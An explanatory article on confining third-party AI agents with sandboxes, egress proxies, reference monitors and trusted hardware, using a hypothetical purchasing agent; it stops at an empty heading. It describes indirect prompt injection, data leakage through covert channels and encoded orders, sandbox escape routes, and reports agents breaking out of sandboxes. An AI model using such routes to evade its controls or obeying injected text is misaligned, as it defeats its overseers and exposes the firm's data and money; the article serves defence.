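# Running third-party AI software with bounded authority: sandboxes, trusted hardware and rollups

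## Running someone else's program on your own data

In computer security, confinement means running someone else's program on private data while preventing the program from passing the data on. The problem dates from the early 1970s, when customers of shared computers ran other people's programs on their own files. It has returned with AI agents, which are AI programs that choose and carry out actions through tools, files, networks or accounts. The firm that uses an agent has seldom written it, but to be useful the agent needs access to the firm's records, its connections and perhaps its money. The firm wants to limit that access to what the job requires, and people outside the firm may want evidence that the agent stayed within the limit.

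Suppose a small firm installs a purchasing agent made by a software company. It may read the folder /invoices and write to the folder /reports. It may contact two online services: a model API, which takes text and returns a language model's answer, and an ordering API, which places orders. It may spend up to $500 a day with three listed suppliers. It may not read /payroll, and it may not disclose the contents of invoices to anyone else. These written rules are the agent's policy.

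### Who distrusts whom

Four parties have a stake in the arrangement. The software supplier wrote the agent. The data owner, here the firm, gives the agent access to invoices and money. The host operator runs the machine and its operating system; suppose the firm rents both from a cloud company. The outside verifier, who could be the firm's insurer or one of the three listed suppliers whose prices appear in the invoices, wants to know whether the agent kept to its policy without having to trust the firm.

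The oldest concern is the data owner's, that the supplier's software may do harm. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes two ways a borrowed program can harm a customer. It may fail to perform as advertised, in which case the wrong outputs give the customer evidence for a claim. It may also leak the customer's data to the program's owner, usually without any sign that this has happened. The supplier, in turn, worries that a customer or host operator could copy a proprietary program.

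The host operator rents the same hardware to strangers and must assume that one of them is hostile. The firm and the software supplier both depend on the operator, who controls the memory that holds the invoices and the program. The verifier may distrust all of them, because any log of the agent's conduct comes from a machine that one of them controls. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a clever attacker can undo a computer's internal records of tampering. The firm may also distrust the verifier, because an auditor who reads every invoice to confirm that they stay private learns what is in them.

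### Authority and the confused deputy

A program's authority is everything it can read, write, contact, sign or spend, which can be more than anyone meant to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether he can change the list, and whether he can change who may change it. If the purchasing agent cannot open /payroll but can edit the settings that govern access to it, its authority includes the payroll.

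Least privilege means that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder pair it with refusal by default, so the agent can reach only what somebody has granted, and the firm doesn't need to forbid /payroll explicitly. The ban on disclosing invoices is harder to enforce because the agent is allowed to read them. Saltzer and Schroeder call such conditions "strings on information" and found them rare and incomplete in the systems of their day.

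A program can misuse its authority even if its code isn't malicious. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Its users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

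According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's permissions, and could not specify which to use. Such authority is ambient, meaning that it backs every request a program makes, whoever prompted the request. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a token for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue more generally that where access depends on lists attached to resources, programs must refer to those resources by names that carry no authority, and that this separation makes a confused deputy possible.

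Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a company blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply such deputies. The purchasing agent, for example, has the firm's ordering account open while it reads invoices from outsiders. A seller has no authority over the firm's money, but the agent does, and the seller's text may steer it. Capabilities would limit the damage but not prevent it, since the agent must hold some token for placing orders and can still misuse it.

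### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

A reference monitor checks each of the agent's actions against the policy before the action takes effect. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The report requires the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody has grounds for believing that the monitor meets the first two requirements.

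Anderson checked a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against this list. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that a register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The check was not always invoked, however, because programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and break-in exercises against it had already succeeded.

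Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that no action can take effect without passing the monitor. They extend it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they are wary of monitors that reuse earlier decisions to save time. If the monitor approves a $300 order in the morning and reuses that approval for an identical order in the afternoon, the agent has spent $600 without the second order being checked against the spending limit.

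The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term more narrowly, for the access control mechanisms of an operating system. The wider sense is more useful for agents, because failures elsewhere do just as much harm. For the $500 limit, the trusted computing base includes the monitor, the operating system under it, the processor and the clock that determines when a new day begins. Anderson stated that his scheme assumed sound hardware, physical protection of the machine and reliable identification of its users. A perfect monitor can therefore protect the firm from the agent yet fail to protect it from a host operator who reads the machine's memory.

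### The confinement problem

Lampson's problem arises after a customer has given a program access to their input. The program must then be unable to send that input to the program's owner. Lampson divided the possible leaks into three classes.

*Storage channels* are places that the program can write to and an outsider can read, immediately or later. A file is an obvious example. A file lock, which prevents two programs from using the same file at the same time, is a less obvious one, because another program can tell whether the lock is set. In the firm's case, /reports becomes a storage channel if the software supplier's support staff can open it.

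*Legitimate channels* carry messages that the program is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, whose figures can encode something besides the price. He thought a strict format could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An order placed by the purchasing agent can leak data in the same way. With three suppliers to choose from and any whole number of cents up to $500, the agent has 150,000 possible orders that comply with the spending rule. A single order can therefore convey about 17 bits to someone who sees it and knows the code, enough to report a rival's quoted price, to the cent, up to $1,500.

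*Covert channels* are ways to pass information through something not meant for communication at all. A program can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can observe the machine slowing down. The signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that suitable coding will get a message through however small the effect, provided it is not zero, though perhaps very slowly. Repairing faulty software does not close such a channel. As *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* puts it, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that functions properly. (Later writers often count storage channels as covert too.)

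Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The rule applies to the purchasing agent because it sends invoice text to the model API. The firm must either trust the company behind that API or find a way to confine it too, and "anyone else" in the policy has to mean anyone besides that company.

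Lampson proposed that the customer determine what a program sends through legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. He conceded that enforcement could add a lot of overhead, and that a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how many bits a channel can carry. Such a limit is probably the realistic aim for a business that buys things every day.

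### Why an AI agent is a hard case

Lampson's program leaks data because its owner wrote it to, but an agent can act against the firm's interests even when its supplier is honest. The agent's software sends the language model a list of messages containing standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The software carries out the call and appends the result to the list, and the model reads the whole list again. An invoice therefore reaches the model in the same stream of text as the firm's own instructions, and nothing forces the model to treat the invoice as data rather than as further instructions.

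Indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker puts in the data an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. It gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft Copilot in 2025 that let an incoming email make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. It also cites work in which adaptive attacks succeeded half the time against eight defences built for indirect injection. That result is from 2025 or earlier and does not measure the models of 2026, but even a defence that rarely fails is a poor basis for a guarantee when an attacker can try again.

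Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and extend with add-ons called skills. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context and ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so anyone who subverts that code could also subvert the checks. Written warnings in an agent's instruction files are a weak safeguard because they work only through the model and later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model should be treated the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose every action needs checking.

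Vetting the software supplier still matters. OpenClaw accumulated over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in about half a year, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. But vetting gives less assurance for agents than for ordinary software, because the code does not determine what the agent will do. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Agents also keep long-term memory by design, whereas Lampson assumed that a confined program must retain nothing from one call to the next.

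His formulation suits agents well because it applies to any program. The firm doesn't need to find out whether an invoice has hijacked the agent if the agent's authority is small enough that the firm can bear the loss. A hijacked purchasing agent can still waste $500 a day on goods nobody wants, or $15,000 in 30 days, without ever breaking its spending rule.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider who cannot inspect the machine has to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, and four devices supply most of it.

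- A *hash* is a short number of fixed length, computed from a file by a public procedure for which nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. Anyone who holds the hash of a program can confirm that a copy matches it to the last bit.
- A *digital signature* is a number computed from a message and a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and is no evidence that the message is true.
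- A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers copy and extend by a common procedure, with each new batch of entries containing the hash of the batch before. A change to an old entry would break the later hashes, and the other computers would reject it as long as enough of them follow the procedure.
- A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, which the participating computers all run on the same inputs and which can hold and pay out money. Such a contract could hold the purchasing agent's budget and reject any payment above $500 a day, though it could not establish that the goods had arrived.

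Three separate questions about the purchasing agent are whether it is confined, whether it is protected from the host, and whether an outsider can check either. The usual way to confine a program is a sandbox, which restricts the files, system calls and network connections it can use. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect a program from the host by running it in a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host cannot read or alter if the hardware works as designed. To help an outsider check, the hardware can sign a statement of which code it loaded. For entries on a shared ledger, rollups execute transactions off a blockchain and post results that the blockchain can check or others can challenge.

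A good answer to one of these questions is no evidence about the others. An agent inside trusted hardware with an open network connection can send every invoice to its maker without the host operator seeing it. If a tightly sandboxed agent runs on an ordinary rented machine, the cloud company can still read the invoices. A firm that has dealt with both dangers may still have nothing to show its insurer except a report that hired testers failed to break in. Anderson wrote of the test teams of his day that from such a failure one can conclude only that the security of the system is unknown.

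## How a sandbox limits files, system calls and the network

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach a disk or a network card. It does this by making a system call, a request such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". A sandbox restricts a program by having the kernel, or a layer in front of it, block some of these requests.

Agents need restrictions in the kernel because they write and run code as part of their work. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the software around a model can inspect a tool call before carrying it out but has no control over a program that the tool then starts. That program still has to make system calls, so kernel restrictions apply to it however the agent started it.

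### A file read

Suppose the purchasing agent runs a script that opens /invoices/march.pdf. Besides ordinary file permissions, Linux has three mechanisms that can stop the script from opening the file: seccomp, namespaces and Landlock.

seccomp acts as soon as the script makes the call. It is a filter that examines the number of the system call and the call's arguments. The agent can't work without opening files, so the filter has to let the call through, and it cannot tell /invoices from /payroll. The file's name reaches the kernel as a pointer, which is an address in memory, and seccomp filters may not follow pointers. (If they could, a program might change the name between the check and its use.) seccomp is useful mainly for removing system calls that the agent never needs, since each of them leads to kernel code that may contain a bug. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox software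 for agents, blocks calls that mount file systems, load code into the kernel or read another process's memory, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. But system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, only a tool for people who build one.

The kernel then looks up the file's name in the script's mount namespace. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some resource, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network devices, and a container is largely a group of processes with their own namespaces. If the firm leaves /payroll out of the agent's file tree, the lookup fails. But *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) argues that namespaces are a poor fit for access control because they lack fine-grained restrictions, and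 that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted programs can manipulate them. For example, an ordinary process may create a user namespace in which it has all of an administrator's powers. Those powers apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process reach kernel code that it couldn't reach before. OpenShell therefore blocks the calls that create user namespaces.

The firm can use Landlock to control which folders the script can access. Landlock lets a process permanently give up rights for itself and every process it later starts. Each file rule names a folder and the actions allowed beneath it, and the kernel refuses any other action of the kinds the ruleset covers. With a rule that permits reading under /invoices and no rule for /payroll, the script can read its invoice but gets an error if it tries to read anything in the payroll folder. Before Linux 6.2, Landlock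 could not stop a program from truncating a file, so an agent without permission to write to a file might still have been able to empty it.

All three mechanisms let the agent call the host's kernel directly, through whatever system calls the filter permits. The mechanisms are also part of that kernel, so /payroll stays closed only if the large amount of code behind the permitted calls has no bugs that would let a program overwrite the kernel's memory.

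### Keeping the agent away from the host's kernel

gVisor, a project begun at Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the first. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the agent's system calls and carries out most of them itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host. The agent can still reach gVisor's own versions of the Linux calls, so gVisor must handle them correctly. A bug there does not by itself give an attacker the machine, because gVisor runs under restrictions of its own, and a full escape usually takes a further bug in the host kernel or a mistake in those restrictions. Such bugs do occur. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier work that documents vulnerabilities in gVisor's network stack.

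WebAssembly prevents the agent from making system calls. It is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, the runtime. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions that the runtime supplies. If those functions are "read the next invoice" and "save a report", the program has no way to refer to /payroll. This protection depends on the runtime translating the instructions correctly and on each supplied function doing no more than it should. WebAssembly suits a fixed program that reads and totals invoices much better than an agent that installs tools and runs shell commands, because those tools expect an ordinary operating system.

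A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with few virtual devices. The agent gets its own complete kernel, and if it breaks that kernel, it controls only the inside of the virtual machine. It can still reach the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, and the few virtual devices that carry data in and out. These and the processor's support for keeping virtual machines apart must be free of exploitable bugs. The interface is far narrower than a full set of Linux system calls, but each sandbox needs memory and start-up time for its own kernel.

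A firm still has to decide separately which files the agent may use. If it shares its whole disk with a microVM, the agent can read everything on that disk, including payroll records, however good the hypervisor is.

### A network request

Suppose the script next sends an order to the ordering API. It requests a connection from the kernel, and the mechanisms that restrict file access are too coarse to allow only that connection. seccomp can refuse whole types of connection but can't filter by address, because the address, like a file path, is passed as a pointer that seccomp can't follow. Landlock can restrict connections by port but not by destination, and nearly every web service uses port 443. A network namespace with no network device blocks all outside traffic, including the order.

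The usual solution is to block all network traffic except to an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes approved connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist. It can also check the HTTP method, which states the type of request, such as GET to fetch data, POST to submit it or DELETE to remove it. According to NVIDIA's description of OpenShell, this lets the firm allow reads but block writes through the same API.

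The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to see a request's HTTP method. OpenShell's proxy issues its own certificates, which the programs in the sandbox accept, then reads each request and encrypts it again for the real destination. This adds the proxy's code for parsing web requests to the trusted computing base, and anyone who controls the proxy can read everything the agent sends. Even a GET request, which is meant only to fetch something, can carry data out of the sandbox in its address, and some services may change something in response to it.

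A proxy can also keep keys away from the agent. The ordering API accepts orders from anyone who presents the firm's secret key. If the agent held the key and leaked it, a thief could order from any computer and bypass the firm's checks. With credential substitution, the agent holds only a placeholder, which it puts where the key belongs. The proxy swaps in the real key just before forwarding an approved request.

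NVIDIA's *Providers* sets two conditions for swapping the placeholder for the real key. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and a separate binding must tie the key to the same host, port and path. If the policy also lets the agent upload files to another site, sending the placeholder there produces an error and the key isn't sent. Docker's agent sandboxes use the same method and fetch the secret on the host only when the proxy needs it.

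The protection covers only the key. According to OpenClaw, a stolen placeholder reveals no credential outside its gateway process, but other private data in the agent's context remains exposed. OpenShell's proxy doesn't alter replies, so the key stays hidden only if no service repeats it in a reply. A hijacked agent can also misuse the key without seeing it, because the proxy attaches it to any request the policy permits. The agent is therefore still Hardy's confused deputy, although it can't give its authority to anyone else.

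### OpenShell as a complete case

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes OpenShell, which combines these parts into one system. The firm gives its policy and keys to the gateway, which creates sandboxes, stores their settings and controls what each user may do. For each sandbox, the gateway uses a driver to set up two separate environments, one for the agent and one for the reference monitor, which NVIDIA calls the supervisor.

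The agent's environment also contains a small process that Abdollahi and colleagues call the broker, which starts the agent and intercepts its network calls. The broker makes no policy decisions because it shares the sandbox with the agent. Both run without administrator rights or Linux capabilities, which are separate portions of an administrator's power and are unrelated to Hardy's tokens.

When the agent tries to open a connection, the broker identifies the program responsible from the kernel's records, so the agent can't simply claim to be a different program. The broker then forwards the request to the reference monitor, which checks the program and destination against the policy, inserts any key the policy allows, opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. Because the agent's own call never opens a connection to the outside, the agent can't redirect the connection by changing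 the address after the check.

An outer network fence around the sandbox blocks every path except the channel to the monitor, so an agent that gets around the broker should still have no network access. With Docker, the agent's container has networking switched off. A virtual machine has no network device. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers, relies on a network rule that does nothing unless the cluster's network software enforces it. The monitor confirms that the boundary is in place before the agent starts, and if the channel to the monitor breaks, the broker freezes the agent.

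File reads never pass through the supervisor, because the kernel itself allows or denies them under the Landlock rules. OpenShell therefore has two reference monitors in practice, and the one for files is the kernel on which the agent runs.

The separation between agent and supervisor may be fairly recent. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, apparently written for an earlier version, describes a supervisor inside every sandbox. The four agents whose file checks Pirch and colleagues found to lack this kind of separation included NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running an OpenClaw-style agent inside a secure runtime. A firm should check which design its installed version uses.

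### The purchasing agent's policy

NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists the fields that an OpenShell policy can contain. The firm's rules would fit them roughly like this:

| Rule | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Read /invoices and system folders such as /usr and /lib | Kernel, through Landlock |
| Writes | Read and write /reports and /tmp | Kernel, through Landlock |
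| Model API | POST to the one path that accepts text for the model | Supervisor |
| Ordering API | GET the catalogue; POST to the path for new orders | Supervisor |

The table already gives the agent slightly more access than the firm intended. Landlock can allow writing without reading, but OpenShell's policy format has only "read-only" and "read-write", so the agent can also read everything in /reports. Asking a model a question means sending it text, so the model API also needs POST, which OpenShell's "read-only" setting for web services excludes.

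Five requests show what the policy does:

1. The agent opens /invoices/march.pdf for reading. A Landlock rule covers the folder, and the kernel opens the file.
2. The agent tries to open a file in /payroll. No rule covers that folder, so the kernel returns an error.
3. The agent tries to connect to a file-sharing site. The site matches no entry, and the supervisor refuses the connection and shows the request to a human operator.
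4. The agent sends the ordering API a DELETE request for an existing order. The destination matches but the method does not, so the supervisor blocks the request, provided that the firm has set the rule to "enforce".
5. The agent sends the ordering API a new order for $900 with a listed supplier. The supervisor forwards it, although it exceeds the daily limit by $400.

Whether OpenShell blocks the fourth request depends on the rule's enforcement setting. The default is "audit", in which the supervisor logs a violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to see whether the rules fit, then switching to enforcement. In the schema reference's sample policy, the entry for the code-sharing site GitHub turns enforcement on, but the entry for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, omits the setting. Under the documented default, OpenShell would log a forbidden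 upload to npm and let it go ahead.

By default, if OpenShell cannot apply all of a firm's file policy, it gives a warning and starts the sandbox anyway, which may leave some files accessible that the firm meant to block. A stricter setting makes the start-up fail instead. An operator who approves a blocked destination, as in the third request, widens the policy for as long as the sandbox exists. NVIDIA's own red team considers that inadequate and wants a person to approve each instance separately, though it also warns that people who face many such prompts start approving them without looking.

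The fifth request succeeds for the more basic reason that an allowlist of destinations and methods can't express a spending limit. OpenShell's rules for this kind of API match the method, the path and the parameters in the address, but the price is in the request body, and the policy has no field for a running total.

### When the kernel or the hypervisor has a bug

Red Hat (2026), a company that sells Linux systems, explains that Landlock, seccomp and the network proxy all rely on an intact kernel, so a bug that lets an attacker corrupt kernel memory defeats all three. Red Hat says the same applies to OpenShell, because its proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the agent. Moving the supervisor into a second container does not help, because containers on one machine use the same kernel. An attacker could then compromise /payroll, the real keys and the log.

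In 2026, as Digital Trends reported, AI agents broke out of sandboxes at leading AI companies and reached real systems outside.

The defense against this danger is to reduce the amount of code the agent can touch. Filtering out unneeded system calls is the easiest step. Giving the agent its own kernel is a larger one, which NVIDIA's red team recommends but doesn't list as a mandatory control. When OpenShell runs the agent in a virtual machine, the supervisor is a process on the host, so an agent that takes over its own kernel still has to break the hypervisor to reach the supervisor. This seems worth the extra memory on a machine that also holds the payroll. Hypervisors have bugs too, which is why Abdollahi and colleagues move the supervisor into separate hardware isolation.

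An agent can also get past a sandbox without a kernel bug if a program outside the sandbox acts on files the agent wrote. Many agent tools run commands named in configuration files, often outside the sandbox, so the red team's mandatory controls include blocking writes to those files. The purchasing agent's /reports folder should hold nothing that other software at the firm would execute.

### What a permitted service can do

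Even a sandbox that works perfectly can grant too much, because when the firm adds a service to the allowlist, the agent can use whatever that service will do for it. Lampson's rule of transitivity therefore applies to every service on the list. If the model API offers web search, the agent can have it fetch pages that the supervisor would have refused. If the ordering API lets customers add a delivery address or message a supplier, the agent may be able to do that too.

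NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any allowed endpoint. Abdollahi and colleagues' design aims to withstand an agent that has taken over its entire virtual machine, but their guarantees exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. Isolation doesn't change what the ordering company does with a valid request, so the firm has to judge each entry by what someone holding the key could read, write, contact or spend through the service.

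A narrow proxy can reduce that reach. The firm could replace direct access to the ordering API with a small service of its own that accepts only a supplier's name from the list of three, an item number and a quantity. The service would look up the price, add up the day's orders and refuse any that would take the total above $500, which would have stopped the fifth request. It would have no function for changing addresses or sending messages. The firm has to write and maintain this service, and its arithmetic becomes part of the trusted computing base, but it is small enough for someone to read in full.

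The firm can also limit how long keys last and what they allow. OpenShell's gateway can itself hold the standing credential, which stays valid until someone cancels it, and obtain short-lived keys from services that support them, so that access ends soon after the task does. If the ordering company offers keys that can place orders but not edit the account, using one protects the delivery address even when a proxy rule is wrong. During the task, a hijacked agent can still use a short-lived key as freely as an uncompromised one could.

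Allowlists also tend to grow. OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a proposed change would exceed the operator's limits and can identify a specific action that would do so. It flags changes that would let the agent use a key at a new host or send requests with a new HTTP method, and flagged changes can't be approved automatically. The prover checks only the permissions in the policy, so someone at the firm still has to read the ordering company's documentation to learn what a POST request can do.

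## How trusted hardware isolates a program and attests to its code

Even with a good sandbox, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, so it can read the invoices, copy the ordering key from the proxy and edit the logs. If the hardware works as designed, trusted execution environments (TEEs) block that access and give outsiders, such as the firm's insurer, evidence of which code is running.

### Keeping the host out

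A hypervisor can normally read a virtual machine's memory and inspect the processor's registers whenever the machine pauses. It also controls the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that Intel TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, divides physical memory into a normal part and a secure part. The memory controller encrypts data written to secure memory, with a different key for each virtual machine. This encryption protects against some physical attacks on the memory chips, and separate checks stop the host's software from reading secure memory. When a virtual machine pauses, the contents of its registers are saved in protected memory, and the processor clears the registers before the host runs.

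Page tables need protection too, because a host that cannot read two encrypted pages might still swap them and make the agent compute with the wrong data. Under TDX, Intel's TDX Module software controls address translation for private memory. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, leaves the page tables with the hypervisor, but the processor checks each access against a table of page owners.

The host still controls when the agent runs and how much memory it gets, so it can stop the agent at any time. It also carries the agent's disk and network traffic, so the agent itself must encrypt that traffic.

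### What each kind of TEE must trust

The types differ in how much they isolate and in whose hardware and software the user must rely on.

| TEE | What it isolates | What the user must trust besides the code inside |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process, called an enclave | Intel's processor and firmware |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's processor, firmware and TDX Module |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's processor and the firmware of its security coprocessor |
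| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The processor and two layers of firmware |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small, restricted virtual machine | Amazon's hardware, hypervisor and signing keys |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Work and data on the graphics processor | NVIDIA's chip, firmware and driver, plus a TEE on the main processor |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because it leaves out even the operating system around the enclave. But its protected memory is limited, and Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, consider it better suited to sensitive parts of an agent, such as the code that handles credentials, than to a whole one. A confidential VM, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, can run an ordinary agent unchanged, but this adds the agent's own kernel and every installed package to the trusted computing base. The hypervisor is still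 left out, which removes a lot of code. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) puts a hypervisor at about 300,000 lines and the Arm firmware that restricts it at about 27,000.

*Kettle* (2026) points out that the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves is Amazon's certificate system, not a processor maker's. An enclave can keep the firm's own administrators from accessing the invoices, but it offers little protection against Amazon, which supplies both the isolation and the evidence for it.

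Language models run on GPUs, so the GPU needs protection too. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, a firm gains very little from running an agent in a TEE if the agent sends invoices to an unprotected model. In NVIDIA's design, the main processor encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

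Two papers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they do, and that the previous generation, the H100, leaves this memory unprotected. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which tested Blackwell chips, describes the memory as behind an access-control firewall but not encrypted. A firewall stops the host's software, but a firm worried about people with physical access to the chips needs to know whether its hardware encrypts the memory. Yin and Wang also found that on machines where several customers share linked GPUs, a customer cannot yet verify the software that manages the links or the routes it has set.

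### Protection in one direction

A TEE protects a program from the host but does not by itself restrict what the program does. This is clearest in SGX, where code in an enclave can read and write the memory of the ordinary process around it, but that process cannot read the enclave's memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) calls this "reverse sandboxing" and notes that confidential VMs and GPUs cannot directly control what an agent does.

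If a malicious invoice hijacks the purchasing agent inside a confidential VM, the hardware protects the agent just as it did before, so the firm still needs a sandbox and a reference monitor. The cloud company can tamper with these if they run on the host outside the TEE, but if they run inside it, they need separation from the agent, which is the problem Airlock addresses.

### Attestation step by step

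Attestation lets a remote verifier learn which code a TEE is running. Suppose the insurer wants evidence about one order that the agent placed after reading an invoice.

1. As the agent's virtual machine loads, the hardware computes the measurement m = Hash(code and configuration).
2. The insurer chooses a random number n, called a nonce, and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent reads the invoice, chooses an order and computes d = Hash(input, output). The input is the invoice and the output is the order.
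4. The agent hands d and n to the hardware, which signs m, d and n together with a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The insurer checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's public key. It also confirms that the firmware is up to date and that debugging, which would open the TEE to inspection, is off.
6. The insurer compares m with the value it expects and n with the number it sent.

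On Intel's and AMD's processors, the signed report has a 64-byte field for the program's own data, so in practice the agent supplies one hash that covers both d and n. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the insurer asked for it, so the host can't reuse an old one.

The hardware computes m itself but only copies d from the program. A program could supply the hash of an invoice it never read, and the signature would still be valid. The insurer can rely on d only if it knows that the code identified by m computes d correctly, so it must check m first.

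The insurer doesn't need to see the invoice when it receives d. If there is a dispute later, the firm can show the invoice and the order, and the insurer can hash them and compare the result with d. But a hash hides its contents only if nobody can guess them. The supplier who sent the invoice knows what it says, and the spending rule allows only 150,000 different orders, so the supplier could hash the invoice with each possible order until the result matched d. Including a secret random value in the hashed data prevents this.

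### Releasing a key only to the right code

Attestation is most useful before the agent receives any data. The firm can store its invoices encrypted in the cloud and keep the decryption key on its own premises. When the agent's virtual machine starts, it generates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report in place of d. The firm makes the same checks as the insurer, then encrypts the invoice decryption key with that public key and sends it to the virtual machine. Only code inside the TEE has the matching private key.

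The report must include the TEE's public key. Otherwise, the host could send the firm a genuine report from the TEE alongside the host's own public key, and the firm would send the invoice key to the host.

The software supplier can use the same procedure to guard its program against copying. It publishes only a small loader, verifies that the loader is running in a TEE and then sends the proprietary code over an encrypted connection. The GPU can be attested as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases its session keys only after its own attestation has passed. Once the firm has released the invoice key, however, it cannot take the key back from code that has already read it.

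### Where the expected measurement comes from

Comparing m with an expected value is useful only if the firm knows which program that value stands for. The firm, or an expert it trusts, would do better to read the source code, compile it and measure the result than to rely on a value published by the supplier, who may be the party it distrusts. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit.

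Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. For example, a compiler may insert the date or the name of the folder it ran in. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes solving this by pinning every dependency to its hash and using tools that always produce the same output from the same input.

Few projects do this. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments, mostly open-source SGX projects, with the rest from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 lacked either source code or a reference measurement to compare with. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 and reproduced the measurement of ten, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. An outsider therefore cannot connect m to any source code for 91% of the deployments.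 Ten of the twelve SGX developers they interviewed neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. For most of these products, then, attestation shows that the code is the developer's but not what it does.

An attested build avoids the need for identical rebuilds. The compiler runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. *Kettle* describes this as shifting trust to the TEE hardware in exchange for checking that takes less work. The verifier must still know the expected measurement of the build tool, so the tool needs a reproducible build of its own, but the same tool can build many programs.

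*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the idea to private source code. The verifier receives the program's measurement and hashes of its source and build settings, but never sees the program itself. This would suit a supplier that refuses to publish its purchasing agent's code. Somebody the insurer trusts still has to read the source that matches the hash, because the build report would be just as valid for bad code.

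### What attestation leaves out

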